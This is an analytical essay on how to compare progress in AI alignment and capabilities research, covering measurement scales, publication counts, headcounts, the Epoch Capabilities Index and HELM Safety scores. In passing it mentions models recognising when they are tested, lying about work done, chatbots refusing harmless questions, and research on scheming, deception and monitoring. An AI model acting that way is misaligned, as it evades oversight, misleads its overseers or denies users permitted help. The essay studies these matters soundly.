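# Comparing rates of progress in alignment and capabilities research without a common unit

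## What is compared, and what a common unit would have to do

Many AI researchers hold that alignment research lags behind capabilities research. Capabilities research aims to enable AI systems to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, leading researchers including Yoshua Bengio warned of such a lag in 2024. Bengio repeated the worry in a February 2026 press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describing a gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place.

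There is no agreed unit for comparing progress in alignment and capabilities research, as there is for comparing two runners' speeds in metres per second. People who say that one "lags" the other also do not all have the same comparison in mind.

### Three readings of "lag"

On the *speed* reading, alignment improves more slowly than capabilities. On the *distance* reading, alignment is further from its goal than capabilities are from theirs. On the *arrival* reading, alignment will reach its goal after capabilities reach theirs.

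Whether alignment lags capabilities can depend on whether we compare speed, distance or arrival. Suppose each field is scored by the percentage of the way it has covered from an agreed start to an agreed goal. Capabilities are at 60 percent and gain 5 points a year, while alignment is at 30 percent and gains 10. Alignment does not lag on speed, because it is moving twice as fast. It lags on distance, because it has 70 points to go and capabilities have 40. It does not lag on arrival, because it will reach its goal in seven years and capabilities will take eight. If alignment were at 10 percent instead, it would need nine years and would lag on arrival too, but the answers for speed and distance would not change.

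The figures are made up, but real statements about AI have the same structure. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post by an alignment researcher, describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough for the higher stakes that capability brings. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a similar position in *An Alien Mind*. He calls the company's GPT-6 Astra model "significantly better aligned" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He fears that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence, which implies that equal rates would not be enough.

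*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the difference between speed and adequacy into symbols. Write $C_{\rm AI}$ for the capability of AI systems, $C_{\rm control}$ for the capacity to control them, and $G$ for the gap between the two. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{dC_{\rm AI}}{dt} - \frac{dC_{\rm control}}{dt}.$$

If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. But the gap can stay within an acceptable margin for some time as it widens, or already be too large even if it never changes. The paper specifies that both quantities in the formula must be on "fixed, commensurate scales". It adds that the formula is not evidence that capability is outpacing control, since showing that would require measuring both.

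When people mix up the readings, their arguments fail to address each other. *AI capabilities research seems to be outpacing AI alignment research* (Matuschak, 2023) records Matthew Barnett's objection that if capabilities were outpacing alignment, each new model should be more misaligned than the last, which is not what people see. Matuschak answers that companies had not tried very hard to align their models until recently. A simpler answer is that Barnett's observation shows only that alignment is not getting worse. Alignment could improve every year and still improve more slowly than capabilities, so the observation does not count against the speed reading. It does count against the view that a lag must already show up as worsening behaviour.

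The arrival reading appears mostly in discussions of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) but remained very worried about future ones. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) reports that Hubinger said in September 2026 that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have one. These statements are compatible, because alignment research can be in decent shape for current systems and still be too late for future ones.

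### Where the fields begin and end

The definitions above assign work to the two fields by what it is meant to do. Classifying work by its effects would be harder, because one piece of work often affects both fields, and researchers dispute where alignment stops and capabilities begin. Pachocki's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He counts it as alignment progress, and it was also key to building the early AI assistants.

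Alignment has parts that could progress at different speeds. Pachocki separates goal alignment (whether the system tries to do what it was asked) from value alignment (whether it holds to general principles when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar). He means value alignment when he talks about the long-term importance of the field, and a measure of how well models follow instructions would mostly miss it.

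Safety research includes alignment research as well as robustness, safeguards against misuse, evaluation and, in some datasets, fairness and explainability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Its priorities range from alignment methods to faster patching of software vulnerabilities and the screening of commercial DNA orders. DNA screening may well save lives, but it doesn't make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Most datasets count safety research, while most people who worry about a lag talk about alignment, so the count can rise even when alignment research is at a standstill.

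The two fields also require different kinds of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that capabilities work demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment work must show what nobody can make it do, even under untested conditions. One success is enough to show that a system can prove a theorem, but no number of well-behaved conversations can show that it would never deceive its user.

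### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

"Progress", like "lag", is a loose word. It can refer to a field's inputs (money, people and computing power), its outputs (what researchers produce, such as papers, methods and tools) or its outcomes (how AI systems then behave).

Arguments that alignment lags often shift between inputs, outputs and outcomes. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with inputs. It estimates about 300 capabilities researchers for every researcher working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can), and counts about 7 people on one OpenAI alignment team in a company of roughly 400. But the author says the problem came to feel real through reading the research and finding little that got at the core difficulties. That is a judgment about outputs, and it could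 hold even if the headcounts were equal. Casper and Mindermann make both an input claim, that investment in capabilities outpaces safety efforts, and an outcome claim, that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage risks.

Of the three, outcomes best fit the word "progress". People who worry that alignment is lagging worry about what AI systems will do, and large budgets and many papers don't guarantee any change in that. Inputs and outputs are still useful proxies and are much easier to count.

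Outcomes depend on adoption as well as research. Casper and Mindermann note that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. On AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, they describe the science as comparatively mature and attribute the bottleneck largely to standards and adoption. It would be a mistake to blame alignment research for such incidents. A fair outcome measure for research would look at how systems behave when their developers use the best methods known, just as people usually judge capabilities by the best system available and not by the average one in use. Such a measure is partly hypothetical, since there may be no system whose developers have applied every method that works.

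### What the numbers can bear

If somebody does produce a number for each field, which comparisons make sense depends on the kind of scale behind the numbers. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard account of scales. It followed a seven-year debate in which a British scientific committee failed to agree on whether anyone could measure human sensation. The paper proposes that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules give different scales. Scales can be told apart by how far one can change the numbers without spoiling their use.

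| Scale | What the numbers carry | Permitted change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and proportions | Multiply by a positive constant | Length |

Temperature and length show why the distinction matters. When a day warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius reading doubles, but the Fahrenheit reading rises only 36 percent, from 50 to 68. The zero on each scale is a convention, so "twice as warm" has no meaning on either. A 20-centimetre plank is twice as long as a 10-centimetre one, and the ratio is the same in inches, because zero means no length in both units.

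Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, describe measuring length by choosing an object such as a foot rule, laying copies of it end to end alongside the thing to be measured, and counting them. Only the choice of the rule is arbitrary. They add that outside physics, people have mostly failed to find an equivalent of laying end to end for attributes like intelligence or loudness. Stevens thought that intelligence tests gave ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones.

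Counts are misleading measures of progress. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a note that reproduces a later version of Stevens's table, lists counts as ratio scales and raw scores as ordinal. Forty correct answers are twice as many as twenty, but they need not reflect twice the ability. Likewise, a field that publishes twice as many papers need not have made twice the progress.

Statisticians have argued over this scheme since Stevens proposed it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the choice of statistical methods. The comparisons below rely only on the arithmetic of rescaling, so that objection does not apply to them.

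### Which comparisons need a shared unit

**Levels.** Saying that alignment is at a lower level than capabilities, or has further to go, requires a unit that applies to both. Without one, the two can't be compared, just as a plank's length can't be compared with a day's temperature. The invented example of 30 and 60 percent avoided this problem by scoring each field against its own start and goal. This is valid even on interval scales, but the result depends on where someone placed the starts and goals. If the goal for alignment were twice as far from its start, its 30 percent would become 15, though no system would behave any differently.

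Comparing yearly gains in points also requires a shared unit, but not a true zero. The speed reading is a comparison of this kind if it means "alignment gained less than capabilities this year".

**Percentage growth.** The speed reading has another version, in which alignment grows by a smaller percentage per year, and this one needs no shared unit. Anyone can say that a tree grew by 50 percent while a savings account grew by 3 percent. What it needs is a ratio scale on each side. Growth from $x_1$ to $x_2$ is

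$$\frac{x_2 - x_1}{x_1}.$$

Growth, $(x_2 - x_1)/x_1$, stays the same when both values are multiplied by a constant, because the constant cancels. But an interval scale also permits adding a constant $b$ to both values, which changes growth to $(x_2 - x_1)/(x_1 + b)$. Depending on $b$, this can take nearly any value. For example, an index that rises from 100 to 110 has grown by 10 percent, but if 90 is subtracted from every score, the same rise is from 10 to 20, which is growth of 100 percent.

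Even on a scale with a true zero, the growth rate depends largely on which quantity is measured. If a model behaves as intended in 98 percent of cases and its successor does so in 99 percent, the success rate has grown by about 1 percent, the failure rate has halved, and the average number of cases per failure has doubled from 50 to 100. All three quantities are on ratio scales and describe the same improvement.

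**Arrival dates** require the least to compare. Each field needs a defined goal and some way to tell whether it has reached that goal, and the two dates can then be compared on a calendar. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, includes a goal for each field. For capabilities, the goal is superintelligence able to overthrow the government, and Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, this could exist within a year. For alignment, the goal is a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it, and he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of delivering control over one. He hopes AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving AI itself. In that case, alignment would arrive after very capable systems, and the length of the delay is what matters.

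Comparing the dates when alignment and capabilities research reach their goals is difficult because it is hard to tell when alignment has succeeded. Alignment research has to show that bad behaviour is absent, so people could believe it had reached its goal and later learn that it had not. It is much easier to tell when capabilities research has reached its goal.

### What a common unit would have to do

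Percentages and dates don't answer the levels question or the simplest form of the speed question. Answering those would require a quantity that can show whether a given amount of alignment progress is larger or smaller than a given amount of capabilities progress.

Such a unit would have to apply to both fields. Luce and Suppes describe a way to get one without laying things end to end. When an attribute has several components, one can find out how much of one component makes up for a change in another. The loudness of a tone, for example, depends on its frequency and intensity, so one can ask how much extra intensity offsets a change in frequency. The equivalent question for AI is how much alignment would have to improve to keep the danger unchanged after a given rise in capability. An answer would work as an exchange rate.

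A common unit would also have to stay stable over time, or a change in the unit would look like a change in the field. Stability is harder to achieve when measuring AI than when measuring the length of a plank. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evaluations designed for one version of a system may need revision for the next. Casper and Mindermann add that developers of new models regularly game and saturate benchmarks, and that some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

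A common unit would also have to track what people care about. Pachocki observes that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A unit built from easy measurements would therefore tend to overstate capabilities progress, and it would capture little about value alignment, which is hardest to measure.

Money meets the first two conditions fairly well. Both fields spend it, and economists know how to correct for inflation. But money is an input, so a dollar that produces nothing counts the same as one that produces a breakthrough. Hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is much closer to what people fear, and work in either field can raise or lower it. However, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how productive safety research is in units of hazard.

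## Publication counts

Papers are the easiest research output to count. Several groups have sorted large collections of AI papers into safety research and everything else, then compared how the two categories grow. A paper count has a true zero, so percentage growth has a definite meaning, but the results depend heavily on which papers are classified as safety research.

### How software sorts the papers

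The largest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. This deliberately broad definition covers alignment with human values, robustness, explainability, bias, fairness and the training of users. It excludes most work on privacy. It also excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, so papers that emphasize benchmark gains are less likely to count.

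ETO's *Documentation* describes how staff turned the definition into a classifier. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each one was about safety. They then wrote 83 rules of thumb, mostly keyword matches, used these to roughly label a larger set of articles, and trained a statistical model on those labels.

In a test on hand-labelled articles, 73.1 percent of those the classifier marked as safety really were (its precision), and it found 79.8 percent of the safety articles in the set (its recall). False positives partly offset missed articles in the total, so at these rates a count of 45,000 would correspond to about 41,000 real safety articles. The classifier may do worse on the full corpus, because ETO drew some of the hand-labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, and precision tends to fall when safety articles are rarer. People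 also disagree about which articles count as safety. When a second person labelled 256 of the articles, the two labels matched 75 percent of the time.

Some of the rules also used an article's publication year as a clue to whether it was about safety. If they treated later articles as more likely to be safety research, part of the growth that ETO reports comes from the classifier itself.

A 2026 study of three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, used a language model instead. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019. It put each paper into one of four classes:

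- AI safety, meaning work on frontier models and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

ETO therefore counts a paper on explainability or fairness as safety research, while the conference study puts it in a different class. Its researchers concede that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and they published the model's reasoning for every paper so others can check it.

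### ETO's figures

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and growth of 315 percent. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312 percent, so yearly output roughly quadrupled. Both put safety at about 2 percent of all AI research.

Safety research could quadruple and remain at 2 percent of AI research partly because the rest of AI research more than doubled from 2017 to 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share of each year's articles can therefore have doubled at most, and a change of that size is easily missed in a single rounded figure for the six-year window.

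ETO's newest data, released in 2026 with *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, cover 2019 to 2024 and suggest that the safety share of AI articles has risen. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 in all. Chinese authors contributed to 459,932 articles on AI of any kind, or a quarter of the total, which implies about 1.8 million. These totals give a safety share near 3 percent, but they are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

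Safety research also grew faster than AI research as a whole in each of the nine countries for which ETO lists both figures. In China, safety articles grew by 365 percent and all AI articles by 119 percent. In Germany, the figures were 139 and 43 percent. The difference was smallest in the United States, where safety articles grew by 66 percent and all AI articles by 35 percent.

### One table, two answers

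The conference study gives yearly numbers, so it shows more clearly how the choice of comparison affects the answer. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the study's counts by subtraction.

| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All other papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,692 | 2,683 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,643 | 3,617 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,643 | 4,612 |
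| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,950 | 4,902 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,518 | 6,417 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,535 | 8,165 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 11,505 | 10,761 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 10,980 | 9,981 |

From 2019 to 2025, the yearly number of safety papers grew about 83-fold, while the number of all other papers grew about 4-fold. Over the same period, the gap between them widened from 2,683 papers a year to 10,761. Safety is therefore catching up when measured by ratio and falling further behind when measured by difference, so this table can be used to argue for either conclusion.

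The two answers can coexist because safety started from so little. Write $S$ for the number of safety papers in a year, $O$ for the number of other papers, and $g_S$ and $g_O$ for their yearly growth rates. From one year to the next, the gap changes by

$$g_O\,O - g_S\,S,$$

so it widens for as long as

$$\frac{O}{S} > \frac{g_S}{g_O}.$$

Between 2019 and 2025, safety papers grew by about 109 percent a year on average and other papers by about 27 percent, roughly a fourfold difference. The gap in their numbers kept widening because there were still 15 other papers for every safety paper in 2025. If both rates held, the gap would peak around 2028, and safety papers would outnumber all the others by 2031. This calculation mostly shows that the 83-fold growth in safety papers should not be treated as a steady trend, so these dates are not forecasts.

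The 83-fold figure is sensitive to small classification errors because it starts from only nine safety papers in 2019. If the language model had wrongly marked one in 300 of that year's other papers as safety, those errors alone would account for all nine. If it had missed nine real safety papers, growth would be 41-fold. Safety still grew faster than everything else when the count starts in 2022, but the size of the difference depends on the starting year. From a base of 48 papers in 2022, safety grew about 15-fold, while everything else grew a little more than 2-fold.

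The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place when the study came out, so that year's paper counts are too low to compare with 2025's. The share of papers on safety is more comparable because it is similar at all three conferences.

The two categories don't match capabilities and alignment research. "All other papers" includes work on fairness, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, so its count overstates capabilities research. The safety category is also much broader than alignment. Its largest topics are interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). The two large topics that most clearly belong to alignment are alignment training and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people struggle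 to check. Together they make up 621 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 27 percent. Some interpretability papers surely belong to alignment too. Some papers also advance both alignment and capabilities, but the scheme assigns each paper to only one class.

### Why the two shares differ

ETO defines safety more broadly than the conference study does, yet its share of 2 or 3 percent is smaller than the 6.1 percent that the conferences reached in 2025. Most of the difference comes from the years covered. ETO's newest figures stop at 2024, and the conference share was tiny until 2023. From 2019 to 2024, the conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9 percent, which is smaller than ETO's share for the same years.

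ETO's lead is smaller than one might expect from its broader definition of safety because its total also includes a broader range of AI research. The three conferences mostly publish new machine-learning methods, while ETO's 1.8 million articles include AI applied to almost anything. Nearly 200,000 of them are about AI in medicine, more than three times the number of safety articles. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, appears on more AI articles than Meta does. A hospital's paper on reading X-rays lowers safety's share but has little to do with whether alignment is keeping up with frontier models. The conferences are a better comparison group for that question, though still a rough one.

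A small share of papers doesn't necessarily mean neglect. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T went on sale. This is a fair point about the early years of a technology, and a paper count can't settle it because it doesn't show how many safety papers would be enough. The analogy weakens as AI systems become more widespread and powerful.

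### New researchers or new labels

Most of the growth at the conferences comes from people outside the established safety organisations. The conference study checked the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of such organisations, programmes and funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The study estimates that the check misses about 10 percent of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the drop in the share of papers with a link.

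This could be very good news for safety if thousands of researchers have taken up its problems, but it could also be relabelling. Someone who tricked image classifiers with doctored pictures in 2019 might trick chatbots with doctored prompts in 2026 and call it safety because the word now attracts readers and funding. Both the language model and ETO's classifier work mainly from titles and abstracts, where authors choose their labels, so a change of wording can move a paper from one category to the other with no change in the research.

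Relabelling probably doesn't explain all of the growth. Adversarial robustness, an old topic, was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous-capability tests, scheming and deception, and monitoring grew from almost nothing. It is hard to see what earlier work researchers could have relabelled as studies of scheming. But the counts can't show how much of the growth is new effort, which seriously weakens the claim that safety research is catching up.

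### What the counts leave out

Some topics that safety researchers often discuss hardly appear at the conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers, the study classed 9 as work on control (preventing harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned), 5 on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it), 3 on biological risks and 2 on the welfare of AI systems. Each paper was assigned only one topic, so some work on control may be counted under monitoring.

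These numbers are better evidence about conferences than about the topics. Much safety research comes out as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, and the conference study describes its data as a picture of how safety enters mainstream AI research, not of the whole safety field. ETO includes preprints but counts only English-language research. Unusual work is hard to find even for reviewers who look for it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tried to include early and hard-to-describe projects, but says it mostly included work that could already fill a paper.

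Estimates of the size of the AI safety literature vary widely between studies. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched for groups of papers that cite one another and kept those in which at least 40 percent of a sample looked relevant. This left eight groups containing 15,197 papers. They called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all". Their total is more than six times that of the conference study and about a quarter of ETO's newest one. The three counts differ in method, period and venue, so all of them could be correct.

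Publication counts also don't measure quality. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) presents a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its compiler started from about 350 known safety papers, gathered thousands more that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models pick out and summarise the ones about safety. The compiler thinks that most of the papers are not substantive, and that their authors mainly want citations and good jobs. The compiler had been in the field for about a month, so this opinion shouldn't carry much weight. Citation counts are evidence against this view. In ETO's 2025 release, safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. However, a few famous papers can raise an average, and a paper can collect many citations without making any AI system safer.

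Weak papers distort a comparison of growth rates only if their share of all papers changes. If half of all papers were worthless every year in both fields, counting only the rest would give the same growth rates. That share is likely to rise in a field that suddenly becomes fashionable, which gives some reason to discount safety's growth more than that of AI research as a whole.

### Papers from the companies

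Counting AI companies' own publications should make the comparison better reflect frontier research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A Gemini model estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

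The result for Anthropic surprised Finke, given the company's reputation for safety, and it may well be an artefact. A commenter on the cross-posted version pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment site. Finke suggested that the company's product teams may have become more vocal. The samples are also small, and a blog post is a different kind of publication from an indexed paper.

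A more damaging objection, from another commenter, is that frontier companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, while many are still willing to publish safety work. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which raises its count of non-safety papers. A lag depends on how the companies divide their work on frontier models, and most of that work is never published.

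Selective publication affects every count in this section, probably in safety's favor. If companies withhold capabilities research and release safety research, safety's share of published papers will be higher than its share of all research. If companies have become more secretive over time, capabilities research has grown faster than the number of capabilities papers.

### Counting people instead

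Headcounts avoid some of these problems, since a researcher counts whether or not her employer lets her publish. They are an input measure, though.

A 2025 analysis listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research and estimated that they had about 620 full-time staff working on it that year, up from about 300 in 2022. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21 percent a year. The analysis counted roughly another 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy.

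Technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences grew 15-fold. Most of the papers probably come from people the headcount never included, since a sevenfold rise in productivity per person is unlikely and only a small share of the papers have links to safety organisations. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university also criticised the headcount for covering only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who do the same work.

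The analysis has no matching series for capabilities researchers, so it can't show which field is growing faster. Arb Research estimated the size of the safety teams at five very large AI companies, which gives some idea of the balance at a single point in time. The highest estimate was under 5 percent of staff and the lowest was under 1 percent. The remaining staff are not all capabilities researchers, since these companies also employ salespeople and lawyers.

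## Benchmark gains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores reflect outcomes more directly than paper counts do, because they measure what AI systems do. Capabilities research has an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, while safety research has a looser collection of tests, few of which developers publish results on.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

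The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, created it because no single benchmark can measure progress for long. Early models fail almost everything on a hard benchmark, and later models pass almost everything on an easy one. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. If most models do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, B is harder, and Epoch can compare a model tested only on A with one tested only on B.

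The approach resembles item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

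$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

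Rearranging the formula shows what one point means:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b).$$

The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Each ECI point adds $\alpha_b$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor that differs between benchmarks, about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and about 1.08 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI fixes the ECI's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless on their own, but that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In Stevens's terms, the ECI is an interval scale, so it would be meaningless to say that capabilities "grew by 16 percent" because the top score rose from 150 to 174.

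The index shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular benchmarks or publish only their best results, and Epoch runs some tests itself to reduce these problems. A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

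### The recent rate

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for models without this feature was 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. Progress roughly doubled in speed in both analyses.

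The newest record is above that trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. Epoch's September trend line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so the new score is at the interval's upper edge. The frontier gained 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, or about 19 a year. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is one data point.

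Small differences between scores deserve little weight, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis and 169 in the November newsletter. Epoch also changed its statistical method that month, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

### How long a benchmark lasts

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too high on it to be distinguished. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025 and was saturated by September 2026, about 14 months later.

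The ECI formula gives similar lifetimes. A model needs about 13 extra ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and about 35 on one with WeirdML's slope. At 14 points a year, the best models would take 11 months on the first and two and a half years on the second.

Saturation also makes steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose the best model scores 50 percent on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and gains 14 ECI points in each of the next two years. Its score rises to 95 percent in the first year and to 99.7 percent in the second. Capability improves equally in both years, but the score gains 45 percentage points in the first and fewer than 5 in the second. This problem affects any comparison between a capability benchmark in the middle of its range and a safety benchmark near the top.

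### What developers report about safety

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, has a chapter on "responsible AI". The term covers safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and more, so it is even broader than safety research. The chapter's clearest finding is that developers report fewer results on responsible AI benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on nine benchmarks of each kind. They had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible responsible AI results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5. The 2024 and 2025 editions described the same gap.

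An empty cell in such a table means only that the company didn't report a result. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the companies run internal evaluations, red-team their models and test alignment, but rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks. A company could make its models much safer each year and still leave every cell empty. The empty cells are therefore direct evidence that developers report safety less than capabilities, but only weak evidence that safety improves more slowly. They also help explain why disagreements about the speed of safety progress can last so long. Independent evaluators don't supply the missing results either, since most of their tests cover reasoning, coding, mathematics and skill with images.

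With more data, somebody could try to build a safety counterpart to the ECI. The ECI method assumes that one underlying quantity drives a model's scores on all benchmarks, which looks doubtful for responsible AI. In experiments described by Stanford HAI, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers with added noise to protect privacy. Privacy improved, but fairness, explainability and accuracy got worse. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 language models and found that GPT-4 led on robustness, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic text. If safety qualities trade off against one another, the trend of a combined safety score will depend on how each is weighted. These studies cover specific tasks and older models, so the trade-offs may be weaker in current systems.

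### Safety scores near the ceiling

HELM Safety is one of the few standard suites that let outsiders compare models from many developers. It combines five benchmarks, which cover social bias, requests related to self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and the best score is 0.98 for both years' models.

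Three companies have several models with both a HELM Safety score and an ECI score, so their models can be followed on both scales.

| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 0.98 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 0.94 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 0.97 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | 0.92 |
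| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 0.91 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 0.93 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 0.95 |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 0.98 |
| | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 0.97 |

All three companies gained more than 16 ECI points over the period. The gap between OpenAI's safety score and a perfect score shrank by more than half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Google's gap barely changed, and Anthropic's grew and then shrank.

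This is some evidence that safety has improved more slowly than capabilities on HELM's tests. A flat score at 0.98 could mean that the test is too easy, but that doesn't explain Google's scores, which had room to rise. A change in policy might explain them, because companies choose how cautious to make their models. A company that decides its chatbot refuses too many harmless questions may accept a lower safety score to fix that. HELM Safety also mostly tests how a chatbot answers harmful or loaded prompts. It barely tests whether a model lies about the work it has done, which is more central to alignment.

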